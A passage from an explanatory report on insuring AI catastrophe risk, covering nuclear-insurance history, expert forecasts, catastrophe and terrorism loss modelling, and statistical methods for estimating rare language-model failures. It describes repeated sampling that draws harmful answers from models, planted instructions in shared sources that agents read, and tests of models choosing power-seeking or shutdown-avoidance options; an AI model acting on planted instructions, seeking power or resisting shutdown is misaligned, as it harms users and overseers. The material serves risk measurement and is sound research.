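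The premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers already knew about the accident. The formula also reflected it, because the 75% came from a loss record in which Three Mile Island was the maximum loss. The estimate covers accidents serious enough to close a plant permanently, which overlap with core damage but are not identical to it. It also assumes that insurers charged nothing extra for taking on an uncertain risk. If they did charge extra, the true p behind the premiums was lower than the estimate.

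In 1973, before the accident, Herbert Denenberg used the price of the last million dollars of liability cover to calculate a probability of 1 in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues doubt his method because plant owners had to buy the full cover, so the price of any one part may have meant little. Dubin and Rothwell later used liability premiums to estimate a probability of about 0.9% a year, at least thirty times the regulators' estimate. They concluded that insurers saw much more danger than regulators did, that the insurance was very expensive to administer, or both.

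| Estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert poll, 1957 | Major accident with failed safety systems | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Denenberg, from premiums, 1973 | Large nuclear accident | 1 in 1,700 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chernick and colleagues, from 1981 premiums | Accident that closes the plant for good | About 1 in 400 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by 1985 | Core melt | About 1 in 3,300 |
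| Dubin and Rothwell, from 1980s premiums | Accident with substantial harm off-site | About 1 in 110 |

The accident record as of 1981 isn't enough to tell with much confidence whether the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 or the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 was closer to the truth. One accident in 517 reactor-years is about 14 times as likely at the insurers' rate, but the 95% confidence interval, from about 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,400, just includes the study's figure. American reactors have since run for over 4,000 more reactor-years without a core melt, and at 1 in 400 there should have been about ten. The danger may still have been that high in the 1970s and fallen later, because operators and regulators made many changes after Three Mile Island. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that, after a serious accident, insurers charged prices that allowed for the official estimate being far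 too low. It does not show that they had rated plants accurately before the accident.

Trout also reviews insurers' record with cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, and concludes that they price risks competently when they recognise them. Before September 2001, many American insurers covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Even for recognised risks, the evidence is mostly that insurers stayed profitable, which they could do without estimating probabilities accurately if premiums were high enough and policy limits capped their losses.

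### Forecasters and underwriters on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, but the gap hardly narrowed.

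The first pair of figures comes to about 1 in 600 a year for the experts and 1 in 3,600 for the superforecasters, if the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century. An insurer who used the experts' figure would charge six times as much as one who used the superforecasters'.

Three years later the institute checked the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts had given this an average probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters by more than experts.

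This is a reason to defer less to superforecasters on how fast AI improves. It doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe, which also depends on what people do with capable systems and how well they protect themselves. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who had forecast well gave similar answers about extinction to those who had forecast badly.

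The Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey covered more ordinary losses. It offered 65 scenarios and received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters. Only four scenarios received enough answers to report, with between 6 and 19 each.

| Scenario | How plausible (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Label for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice | 2.82 | 3.8 | Medium |
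| Products designed or made by AI must be recalled | 1.45 | 3.15 | Medium |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.6 | 3.15 | Medium |
| An AI malfunction takes systems offline | 3.42 | 2.87 | Minor |

The labels understate the losses respondents expected. On the survey's scale, 3 means medium and 4 means sizeable, so 3.8 is much closer to sizeable. The Lloyd's Market Association rounded plausibility scores to the nearest label but seems to have rounded size scores down. The averages also hide sharp disagreement. In the bad-advice scenario, 58% of respondents thought a loss might reach the full policy limit, though at most 19 people answered, so this is no more than 11 people. For the system outage, over a third expected a loss of about 15% of the limit, while a quarter expected a loss of the full limit.

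Respondents judged the size of one claim relative to the limit of one policy. A loss could be minor on that scale and still ruin an insurer if a fault in a shared model produced 10,000 such losses in a week. The survey is therefore not evidence that accumulation risk is low. Many respondents also told the organisers that the questions were hard to answer.

### What agreement is worth

Averaging the answers of many experts removes errors that differ from person to person. It does not remove errors they share. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the variance of the average of n answers is

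σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Experts on AI risk read the same papers, see the same test results and often know one another, so their errors may well be correlated. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the average of a hundred estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. In a Delphi study, some of the agreement also comes from the procedure, which shows people the group's answer and invites them to reconsider.

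Agreement among experts shows that an estimate is more than one person's opinion, and that another panel with the same background would probably produce a similar one. Agreement is more informative when the experts reach it from different evidence. If engineers working from test results and underwriters working from claims arrived at similar figures without seeing each other's work, they would be less likely to have made the same mistake.

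Disagreement between experts is useful if an insurer asks whether it would change a decision. If a catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer, it needs to cap the cover whether the probability is 1 in 600 or 1 in 3,600 a year. The difference matters only when the insurer could survive the loss and has to set a price.

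## Estimating losses from imagined disasters

An insurer can find out whether it would survive a catastrophe without knowing how likely the catastrophe is. It has to imagine the event in enough detail to work out which customers would claim and what it would owe each of them. Insurers do this for hurricanes and earthquakes with computer programs called catastrophe models, which have four parts:

- **Event set:** thousands of possible storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability.
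- **Exposure:** the insured buildings, with the location, construction and value of each.
- **Vulnerability:** the share of a building's value that a given wind would destroy. A wind that costs a brick house 10% of its value might cost a mobile home half.
- **Loss:** what the insurer owes after applying each policy's deductible and limit to the damage.

The program simulates the damage each storm would do to every building and adds up the claims. Suppose an insurer faces only four possible storms, and at most one a year.

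| Storm | Chance per year | Insurer's loss | Chance per year of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4% | $40 million | 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| Strong | 0.6% | $150 million | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Severe | 0.3% | $400 million | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | $900 million | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying each loss by its yearly chance and adding the results gives an average loss of $4.6 million a year, which the insurer needs to set prices. The last column gives its probable maximum loss, the largest loss it plans for. This is $150 million if the insurer plans for a 1-in-100-year loss and $400 million for a 1-in-250-year loss. The extreme storm would cost $900 million, so neither figure is a true maximum. Over 30 years, the insurer has about a 26% chance of at least one year with a loss of $150 million or more.

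The probable maximum loss depends heavily on the probabilities of the rarest events. If the extreme storm were four times as likely, the 1-in-250-year loss would rise from $400 million to $900 million. Meteorologists can check their storm probabilities against more than a century of records.

### Hurricane Andrew

Karen Clark founded the first catastrophe modelling firm in 1987, but most American insurers kept estimating hurricane losses from their own past claims. On 24 August 1992, Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami. Within hours, Clark's firm told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which some underwriters refused to believe. Insured losses eventually reached about $15.5 billion, and about a dozen insurers failed.

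Past claims had misled insurers because few severe hurricanes had hit Florida in the previous decades, while developers had been building many houses along the coast. A model can simulate a storm from the 1920s hitting the houses of the 1990s. After Hurricane Andrew, insurers quickly adopted the models and began to collect better data on the buildings they covered.

A model can still leave out something important. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the modelling firms' first estimates were mostly below $30 billion, but insurers eventually paid about $41 billion. The first estimates were too low partly because they did not allow for the failure of the levees around New Orleans.

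### The terrorism data call

Insurers have no real equivalent of weather records for terrorism, because terrorists choose their targets. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers had too little data to price the risk of another attack. Many sharply raised premiums or excluded terrorism from coverage, according to a committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). This threatened construction, because lenders often require insurance before they finance a building.

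Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most commercial policies, though customers need not buy it, and the government shares the largest losses. To monitor the programme, Treasury officially requests figures from insurers each year in what is known as a data call. In every mandatory call since 2017, insurers have also estimated their losses from a fictional attack written by Treasury's Federal Insurance Office.

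Insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums are exempt from the data call. Other small insurers must report but don't have to answer the question about the attack. That question goes to larger American insurers, foreign insurers, and captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. The larger American insurers that responded in 2026 held at least 99.7% of that group's premiums. Treasury puts the response rate for foreign insurers at 85% to 95%.

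In one exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes in Atlanta during a working day. Some accounts date it to 2023 and others to 2024 because, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), the question was part of the 2024 data call but the imagined explosion happens in 2023.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a more elaborate scenario, in which terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The form gives the coordinates to six decimal places. It assumes that every building within 100 metres is a total loss, that property between 100 and 300 metres away loses half its value, and that property between 300 and 500 metres away loses a quarter. The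 explosion hits eleven data centres, and 40% of the workers in the zone die.

At the same moment, the group releases malware that shuts down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, the next after three days and the last after a week.

| Data call | Imagined attack | Estimated insured loss | Government's share before recovery |
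|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Radiological car bomb, Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2026 | Aircraft and malware, Ashburn | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

In the Ashburn scenario, wrecked buildings and dead or injured workers account for only about $1.6 billion. Nearly all the rest comes from cyber policies, mostly for income that businesses across the country lose while the cloud provider is down.

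An insurer can estimate insured losses one customer at a time. In the scenario, the average service is down for 73.5 hours, but an online shop that earns $10,000 of profit an hour might wait a week for its service to return. If its policy starts paying after 12 hours, the covered loss is 156 hours × $10,000, or $1.56 million. If the policy has a $1 million limit, the insurer owes only that amount. A competitor with a backup on another cloud might claim nothing.

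The $14.6 billion total may combine losses from different outages. Under the form's instructions, each insurer chooses the large cloud provider whose outage would cause it the greatest loss. If one insurer chooses Amazon and another chooses Microsoft, the total is too high for either outage, although each insurer still learns its own worst case. Other instructions make the total too low, because insurers leave out lawsuits and regulatory fines, and small insurers don't answer.

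### One insurer's share

The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible D, equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the relevant kinds of insurance the year before. If its loss L is larger than that,

government pays 0.8 × (L − D)

insurer pays D + 0.2 × (L − D)

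An insurer with $1 billion of premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If it loses $500 million, the government pays 80% of the remaining $300 million, or $240 million, and the insurer pays $260 million. An insurer with $10 billion of premiums has a deductible of $2 billion, so it would pay the whole $500 million itself. Captives have small premiums and sometimes very large policies, which is why they received nearly all of the government's money in the Atlanta exercise.

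If the industry's own payments are below a threshold, which is $58.7 billion for 2026, Treasury must then use surcharges on commercial policies to collect 140% of what it spent. In the example, it would collect $336 million after spending $240 million. Businesses that declined terrorism cover would also pay the surcharge. The programme does not cover insured losses above $100 billion in a year, and neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay them.

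The programme expires at the end of 2027. In January 2026 a House committee voted 51 to 2 for a bill to extend it to the end of 2034, and senators introduced a similar bill in April. Both bills were pending when Treasury reported in June.

### Cyber disasters, imagined and real

Lloyd's of London has used invented disasters since the 1990s to check whether its syndicates, the groups of investors who back its policies, have taken on too much risk in one place. Each syndicate must estimate its losses from a set of "realistic disaster scenarios" that includes hurricanes, earthquakes, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. A bad result can affect how much insurance the syndicate may sell.

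Lloyd's has also worked with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies to publish estimates of losses to the whole economy. *Business Blackout* (2015) describes a hypothetical attack in which hackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power. The mildest version costs the economy $243 billion and insurers $21.4 billion. *Bashe Attack* (2019), by a group that included both organisations, describes ransomware that spreads by email to companies around the world. The worst version costs $193 billion, of which insurers pay $27 billion.

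Several real events resemble these scenarios closely enough to compare. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries. In June, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and reached companies such as Maersk and Merck. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

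| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Business Blackout*, mildest version (imagined) | $243 billion | $21.4 billion | 9% |
| *Bashe Attack*, worst version (imagined) | $193 billion | $27 billion | 14% |
| WannaCry | About $4 billion | About $60 million | 1.5% |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | About $3 billion | 30% |
| CrowdStrike, largest US companies only | About $5.4 billion | $0.5–1.1 billion | 10–20% |

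The figures for the real events are estimates too. Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud outages, published the CrowdStrike figures within days and left out Microsoft's own losses. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the worldwide insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

The imagined disasters cost roughly 20 to 60 times as much as the real ones. Their writers meant them to be extreme, and a few years without such a disaster prove little, so this gap doesn't show that the scenarios are exaggerated. The comparison does show that insurers can estimate the cost of an ordinary cyber disaster to within a factor of about four in a matter of days, and that the share they pay varies widely.

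NotPetya also caused losses that insurers had not been counting. By one industry estimate, about 90% of the insured loss came from policies that were not written for cyberattacks. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers spent years arguing in court that the attack was an act of war. An insurer that had run the scenario only on its cyber policies would have missed most of the loss.

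CrowdStrike's faulty update is the closest precedent for a bad update to an AI model, because a trusted supplier sent a fault to many customers at once with no attacker involved. The computer crashes were obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But if a model update made an assistant slightly worse at checking contracts, customers might rely on its mistakes for months before anyone noticed.

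Treasury has also tried to estimate the probabilities of cyber disasters. It used a commercial model to simulate attacks 10,000 times on a synthetic set of about two million policies, built from figures for 61 insurers. For a ransomware worm that attacks a common operating system, the average loss was $239 million a year. The model showed no loss at the 1-in-50-year level, $3.3 billion at 1 in 100, and $49 billion at 1 in 1,000. That last figure depends on roughly the ten worst of the 10,000 results. More simulations would make it steadier but wouldn't correct a wrong guess about how often such worms occur.

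### How one AI fault could reach many policyholders

Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper for CyberCube, sort AI losses into six families:

- legal trouble from how a company built or trained a model
- bad information that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that the AI carries out itself
- physical damage
- attacks that exploit AI
- failures of a shared supplier

This is a start on an event set, but an insurer would also need a frequency and a loss for the events in each family.

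A model fault is an obvious source of accumulation risk, since three providers supply over 80% of deployments. It is not the only one.

| Route | How one fault reaches many customers | What an insurer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | An update makes the same answers wrong at every firm using the model | Which model each customer uses, and for what |
| Cloud host | An outage stops every AI system on the same servers | Where each system runs, and whether it has a backup |
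| Shared tools and data | An attacker plants instructions in a source that many agents consult | Which outside tools and sources each agent can reach |
| Common code | AI assistants give many programmers the same code, and a hacker finds a flaw in it | What software each customer runs |
| Interacting agents | Agents react to one another's actions until a small error becomes a large one | Which other agents each customer's agents deal with |
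| Court ruling | A judge finds a common practice unlawful | What customers did in past years, under old policies |

The last two routes don't require anything to break. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs, most of them working as intended, were reacting to one another.

A court ruling can also create losses from past work, which a catastrophe model that starts with an outage would not include. In February 2025, a US court ruled that Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, had not made "fair use" of Thomson Reuters' material when it trained its AI. The case is under appeal, but if other courts follow the ruling, companies that trained models the same way could become liable for work they finished years ago. Insurers faced similar losses from asbestos when courts found manufacturers liable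 for exposures going back decades.

Insurers mostly lack the information in the table's last column. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. They expect answers to questionnaires to be incomplete or soon out of date.

Suppose 4,000 of an insurer's customers use a model that receives a faulty update, and each customer that suffers a loss claims $200,000. If 5% of them use the model for work where the fault causes a loss, the insurer owes $40 million. If half do, it owes $400 million. The insurer may not know how its customers use the model, whereas insurers before Hurricane Andrew knew which town their customers' houses were in.

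### Stress tests for banks

Banks go through a similar exercise called a stress test, in which a regulator writes a scenario such as a deep recession, banks estimate their losses, and the regulator checks whether they have enough capital. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. It accused them and the government of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

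When the report came out, the Bank replied that it was already taking steps to assess AI risks. The Financial Conduct Authority said it would review the report. It had said earlier that it did not want special rules for AI because the technology changes too fast. Rapid change is a reason to avoid detailed rules but not stress tests, since a regulator can write a new scenario every year.

Trout and colleagues propose something similar for insurers. They recommend that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office commission AI catastrophe scenarios, with the US office doing so through the terrorism programme.

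### An AI data call

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) make the fullest case for estimating losses from imagined disasters in an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. Carpenter also co-wrote *Dark Speculation*, which sets out the theory of repeated scenario writing. The essay proposes that the US government write scenarios of AI catastrophe each year and have insurers estimate the losses. RAND has already run war games about losing control of AI, but these don't produce systematic cost estimates, which insurers have the staff and software to supply.

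The essay puts spending on the terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year, excluding the insurers' own time. Treasury estimates that a large insurer needs about 90 hours to complete the whole form, which would cost $9,000 at $100 an hour. Even if an AI version took ten times as long, it would be cheap compared with the losses in question.

Carpenter and colleagues also argue that only a government can get nearly every insurer to take part. They compare 57 firms in the Lloyd's exercises of 2023 with an estimate of more than 700 in the 2017 data call. But the 700 would include small insurers, which don't have to estimate losses from the invented attack. They add that Treasury checks its catastrophe estimates against similar figures from the states. But the check Treasury describes in its 2026 report compares premiums, so it does little to show whether anyone's loss estimates are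 right.

They offer terrorism insurance as proof that an apparently uninsurable risk can become insurable. Cover is now widely available, but Congress committed the government to sharing losses in 2002. The data call began only in 2016, so it can't explain the market's early recovery. Treasury concluded that private insurers still could not absorb terrorism risk alone. This history supports data calls more as a way to manage a government programme than as a way to create a market.

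Some critics think the terrorism programme is the wrong starting point. In a comment to Treasury, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the programme was not designed for cyber risk, and that terrorism probably causes only a fraction of the cyber losses that companies want to insure. The mismatch is worse for AI. Because the law covers acts that people commit to coerce the public or the government, it could cover a terrorist's use of AI to shut down a power grid but not a faulty model update. Treasury could still borrow the method, though it might need new authority from Congress to require answers about accidents.

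Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears by playing down the least plausible catastrophes. But in the terrorism data call, insurers must assume that a given attack has happened and estimate only the losses, so an underwriter who thinks the scenario absurd cannot say so on the form. An AI data call would have to collect probabilities too, as *Dark Speculation* proposes, and these would have all the weaknesses of other expert probabilities.

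Measuring only what insurers would pay can also understate the danger. If every insurer excluded AI losses, the estimated loss from an AI scenario would fall to almost nothing, while the danger to everyone else stayed the same. Officials could avoid this by asking for two estimates, one under current policies and one that ignores the exclusions. The difference would show how much of the loss customers would have to bear.

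Even the second figure would leave out most of the harm to society. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Insurers can estimate the claims on their policies, but economists would have to estimate the slowdown, and public health experts would have to estimate the deaths and injuries among uninsured people.

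The essay acknowledges that AI catastrophes might be much larger than most terrorist attacks, perhaps global, with one disaster leading to others. But it argues that an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already study in other scenarios. This is a good answer for a week-long cloud outage, where the losses would be about the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. It is weaker for a loss of control that continues for months, because estimators would have no blast zone, no list of affected buildings and no date when services return.

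Carpenter and colleagues give the example of an attack on nuclear plants that would cost more than $240 billion. Treasury produced its nuclear estimates with commercial models, not by asking insurers. Insurers' answers are less informative for a disaster that large, because most policies have a limit and an insurer can't pay more than it has. A catastrophe that bankrupted every insurer would therefore produce much the same insured loss as one ten times worse.

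An AI data call would therefore be most useful for large but survivable accidents, such as a faulty update to a popular model. If every insurer were asked about the same model provider, their answers would add up to the cost of a single event, unlike those for Ashburn. Insurers would also have to identify which customers depend on that provider. Many would probably leave that part of the form blank in the first year, and regulators would learn from the blanks how little insurers know about their own exposure.

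## Experiments that estimate very rare model failures

Insurers can estimate what a faulty model update would cost them, but to set a price they also need to know how often such faults occur. Ordinary testing can't measure the rate of very rare failures, because the rule of three would require billions of clean runs. Researchers have recently adapted statistical methods that need far fewer runs but more assumptions.

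A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Many safety tests collect only one answer per request, often using greedy decoding, in which the software always chooses the most likely token.

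Angell and colleagues measured how much such tests miss. They sent five openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 random ones, which came to over three million answers per model. Another language model judged the answers.

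| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on 5 of the 313 requests in the single test and on about 230 after 10,000 attempts. Phi-4 looked only slightly safer in the single test, with 3 failures, but was much safer when Angell and colleagues repeated the requests.

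These figures matter most for deliberate misuse. If a request gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A criminal could automate the requests, but would have to pick out the useful answer and avoid the developer's attention.

### Rare requests and rare answers

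A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one request in a million always causes the failure and the others never do, or that every request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. In general, if a request x causes the failure with probability p(x), the overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over all the requests people send.

A tester looking for a failure that depends on the request has to search for the request that causes it, because repeating a harmless one won't help. If the failure depends on random sampling instead, any request can produce it, but the tester needs about a million answers to see one failure.

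The cause of a failure also affects whether an insurer can pool the losses. If the failure depends on the request, a customer whose staff send that request every day may suffer the same loss every day, and so may other firms in the same business. If it depends on random sampling of the model's output, losses fall on customers independently, which makes them easier to pool.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, credit Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton with the formal statement of the problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton considered a model M that always chooses its most likely next token. Given a random input x from some specified source D, they asked how likely the model is to produce a particular token t:

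q = P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

Only the input is random here. Angell and colleagues instead keep the request fixed and study the randomness in the answer. A complete estimate for a chatbot would need to account for both kinds of randomness, because users send different requests and the same request can produce different answers.

### Forecasting from the worst requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) deals with both kinds of randomness. The researchers measure p(x), which they call the elicitation probability of a request, for a small sample of requests. They then use the largest values in that sample to forecast the largest values in a much larger set of requests.

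The largest values account for much of the risk. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer adds as much to the expected number of harmful answers as 10,000 requests with a one-in-a-million chance each. The largest values are also easier to predict than one might expect, because under fairly general conditions those in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Hydrologists use this result, which comes from extreme value theory, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from the worst floods of past decades.

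Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. They turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If one request in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n the pattern predicts a straight line:

ψ ≈ c + d × ln n

They fit the line's constants, c and d, to the ten highest scores in the sample, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 requests and gets the first two rows of this table. For simplicity, the line here goes through only those two points.

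| Share of requests | Elicitation probability they reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by the same fraction, here two-thirds. The tester may have seen no harmful answers in ordinary use of the 1,000 requests, but should expect one of 100,000 similar requests to get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

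To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with a particular sentence containing harmful information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the sample was 900 requests and the forecast covered 90,000.

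The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than those percentages suggest. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make the model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

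Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests gets the harmful reply when each is sent once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

The chance that at least one of many requests triggers a failure can be high even if no single request triggers it often. For up to 500,000 requests, forecasts from samples of 1,000 had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

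In another test, which involved no attempt at misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average. They warn that a model may behave differently in open-ended use than it does on multiple-choice questions.

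The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the sample. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked a forecast that long. The line is also based on only ten values, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. Finally, Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the later requests from the same source, whereas real users change their requests as they learn what a model can do.

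### Sampling from an altered model

A forecast is only as good as the elicitation probabilities behind it, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes many thousands of answers. Importance sampling can reduce the number. The tester makes an altered copy of the model that fails often, samples answers from the copy, and then corrects for the alteration. If the original model gives an answer y with probability p(y) and the copy gives it with probability q(y), the estimate from k answers is

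(1/k) × [w(y₁)h(y₁) + w(y₂)h(y₂) + … + w(y_k)h(y_k)], where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The weight w(y) reduces the count of each harmful answer by the same factor by which the alteration increased its probability.

Suppose a model can answer a request harmfully in two ways, A and B, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. A tester could use either of two altered copies of the model.

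| | Original model | Balanced copy | Unbalanced copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer A | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Probability of answer B | 9 in 100,000 | 45% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weight of A | | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Weight of B | | 0.0002 | 0.9 |

In 1,000 answers from the balanced copy, about 500 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. It will typically be off by about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million answers to be as accurate.

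The unbalanced copy fails just as often, but it almost never gives answer B. About 90% of 1,000-answer samples will contain no B, and the estimate will then be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. When B appears once, its large weight makes the estimate about nine times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who runs the experiment once will probably get a number that looks precise and is far too low.

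Angell and colleagues made their copies by shifting the models' internal activity away from refusal, and used a program to search for the settings that made the importance weights vary least. With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, they largely reproduced the results of 10,000 ordinary answers, 10 to 20 times as many. They also measured flattery and invented facts in reply to innocent questions. Importance sampling helped most with flattery, the rarer of the two.

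These savings apply to probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and the check on the method's accuracy at that level is weak. A request with that estimated probability had produced one harmful answer in 10,000, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers, so their comparison doesn't show how accurate the method is for rarer failures.

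In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probabilities they could calculate. In most of their tests, the event was that a chosen token appears somewhere in the model's text. The model assigns a probability to every token at every step, including tokens that the software doesn't draw. By adding up the relevant probabilities over many texts, the researchers could work out how likely a token was to appear without waiting for it to do so. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% of its true value by ordinary counting would take about 100 billion runs.

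They then estimated the same probabilities without using that shortcut. Their method trains the altered copy in small steps to make the event more likely, and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. If the weights become too uneven, the program increases the penalty. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after counting the computation needed to train the copy.

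The estimates were still rough. On the smaller of the two models, using 128 answers per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth on average, or a factor of about 16. An event with a true probability of one in 100 million could therefore be estimated at anywhere from about one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. That is a wide range for setting an insurance premium, but a regulator may be able to use it to tell whether a failure will happen daily or once in several years.

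Both models were small. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the version of Gemma 2 used has about 2.6 billion. The texts in the rarest tests were at most 50 tokens long for GPT-2 and 10 for Gemma.

Training also needs a signal that points toward the failure before it happens. If the failure is an agent destroying important data, the signal might be the probability that it issues a delete command. But an agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it. A copy trained with this signal might rarely overwrite data, and the estimate would then miss most failures that happen that way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that steady weights among observed failures cannot prove that there are no others.

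### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another method, multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into several common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model writes an absurdly long answer. In one experiment, they sent 1,000 random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting and proceeded as follows:

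1. They kept the 100 prompts with the longest answers, all of at least 878 tokens.
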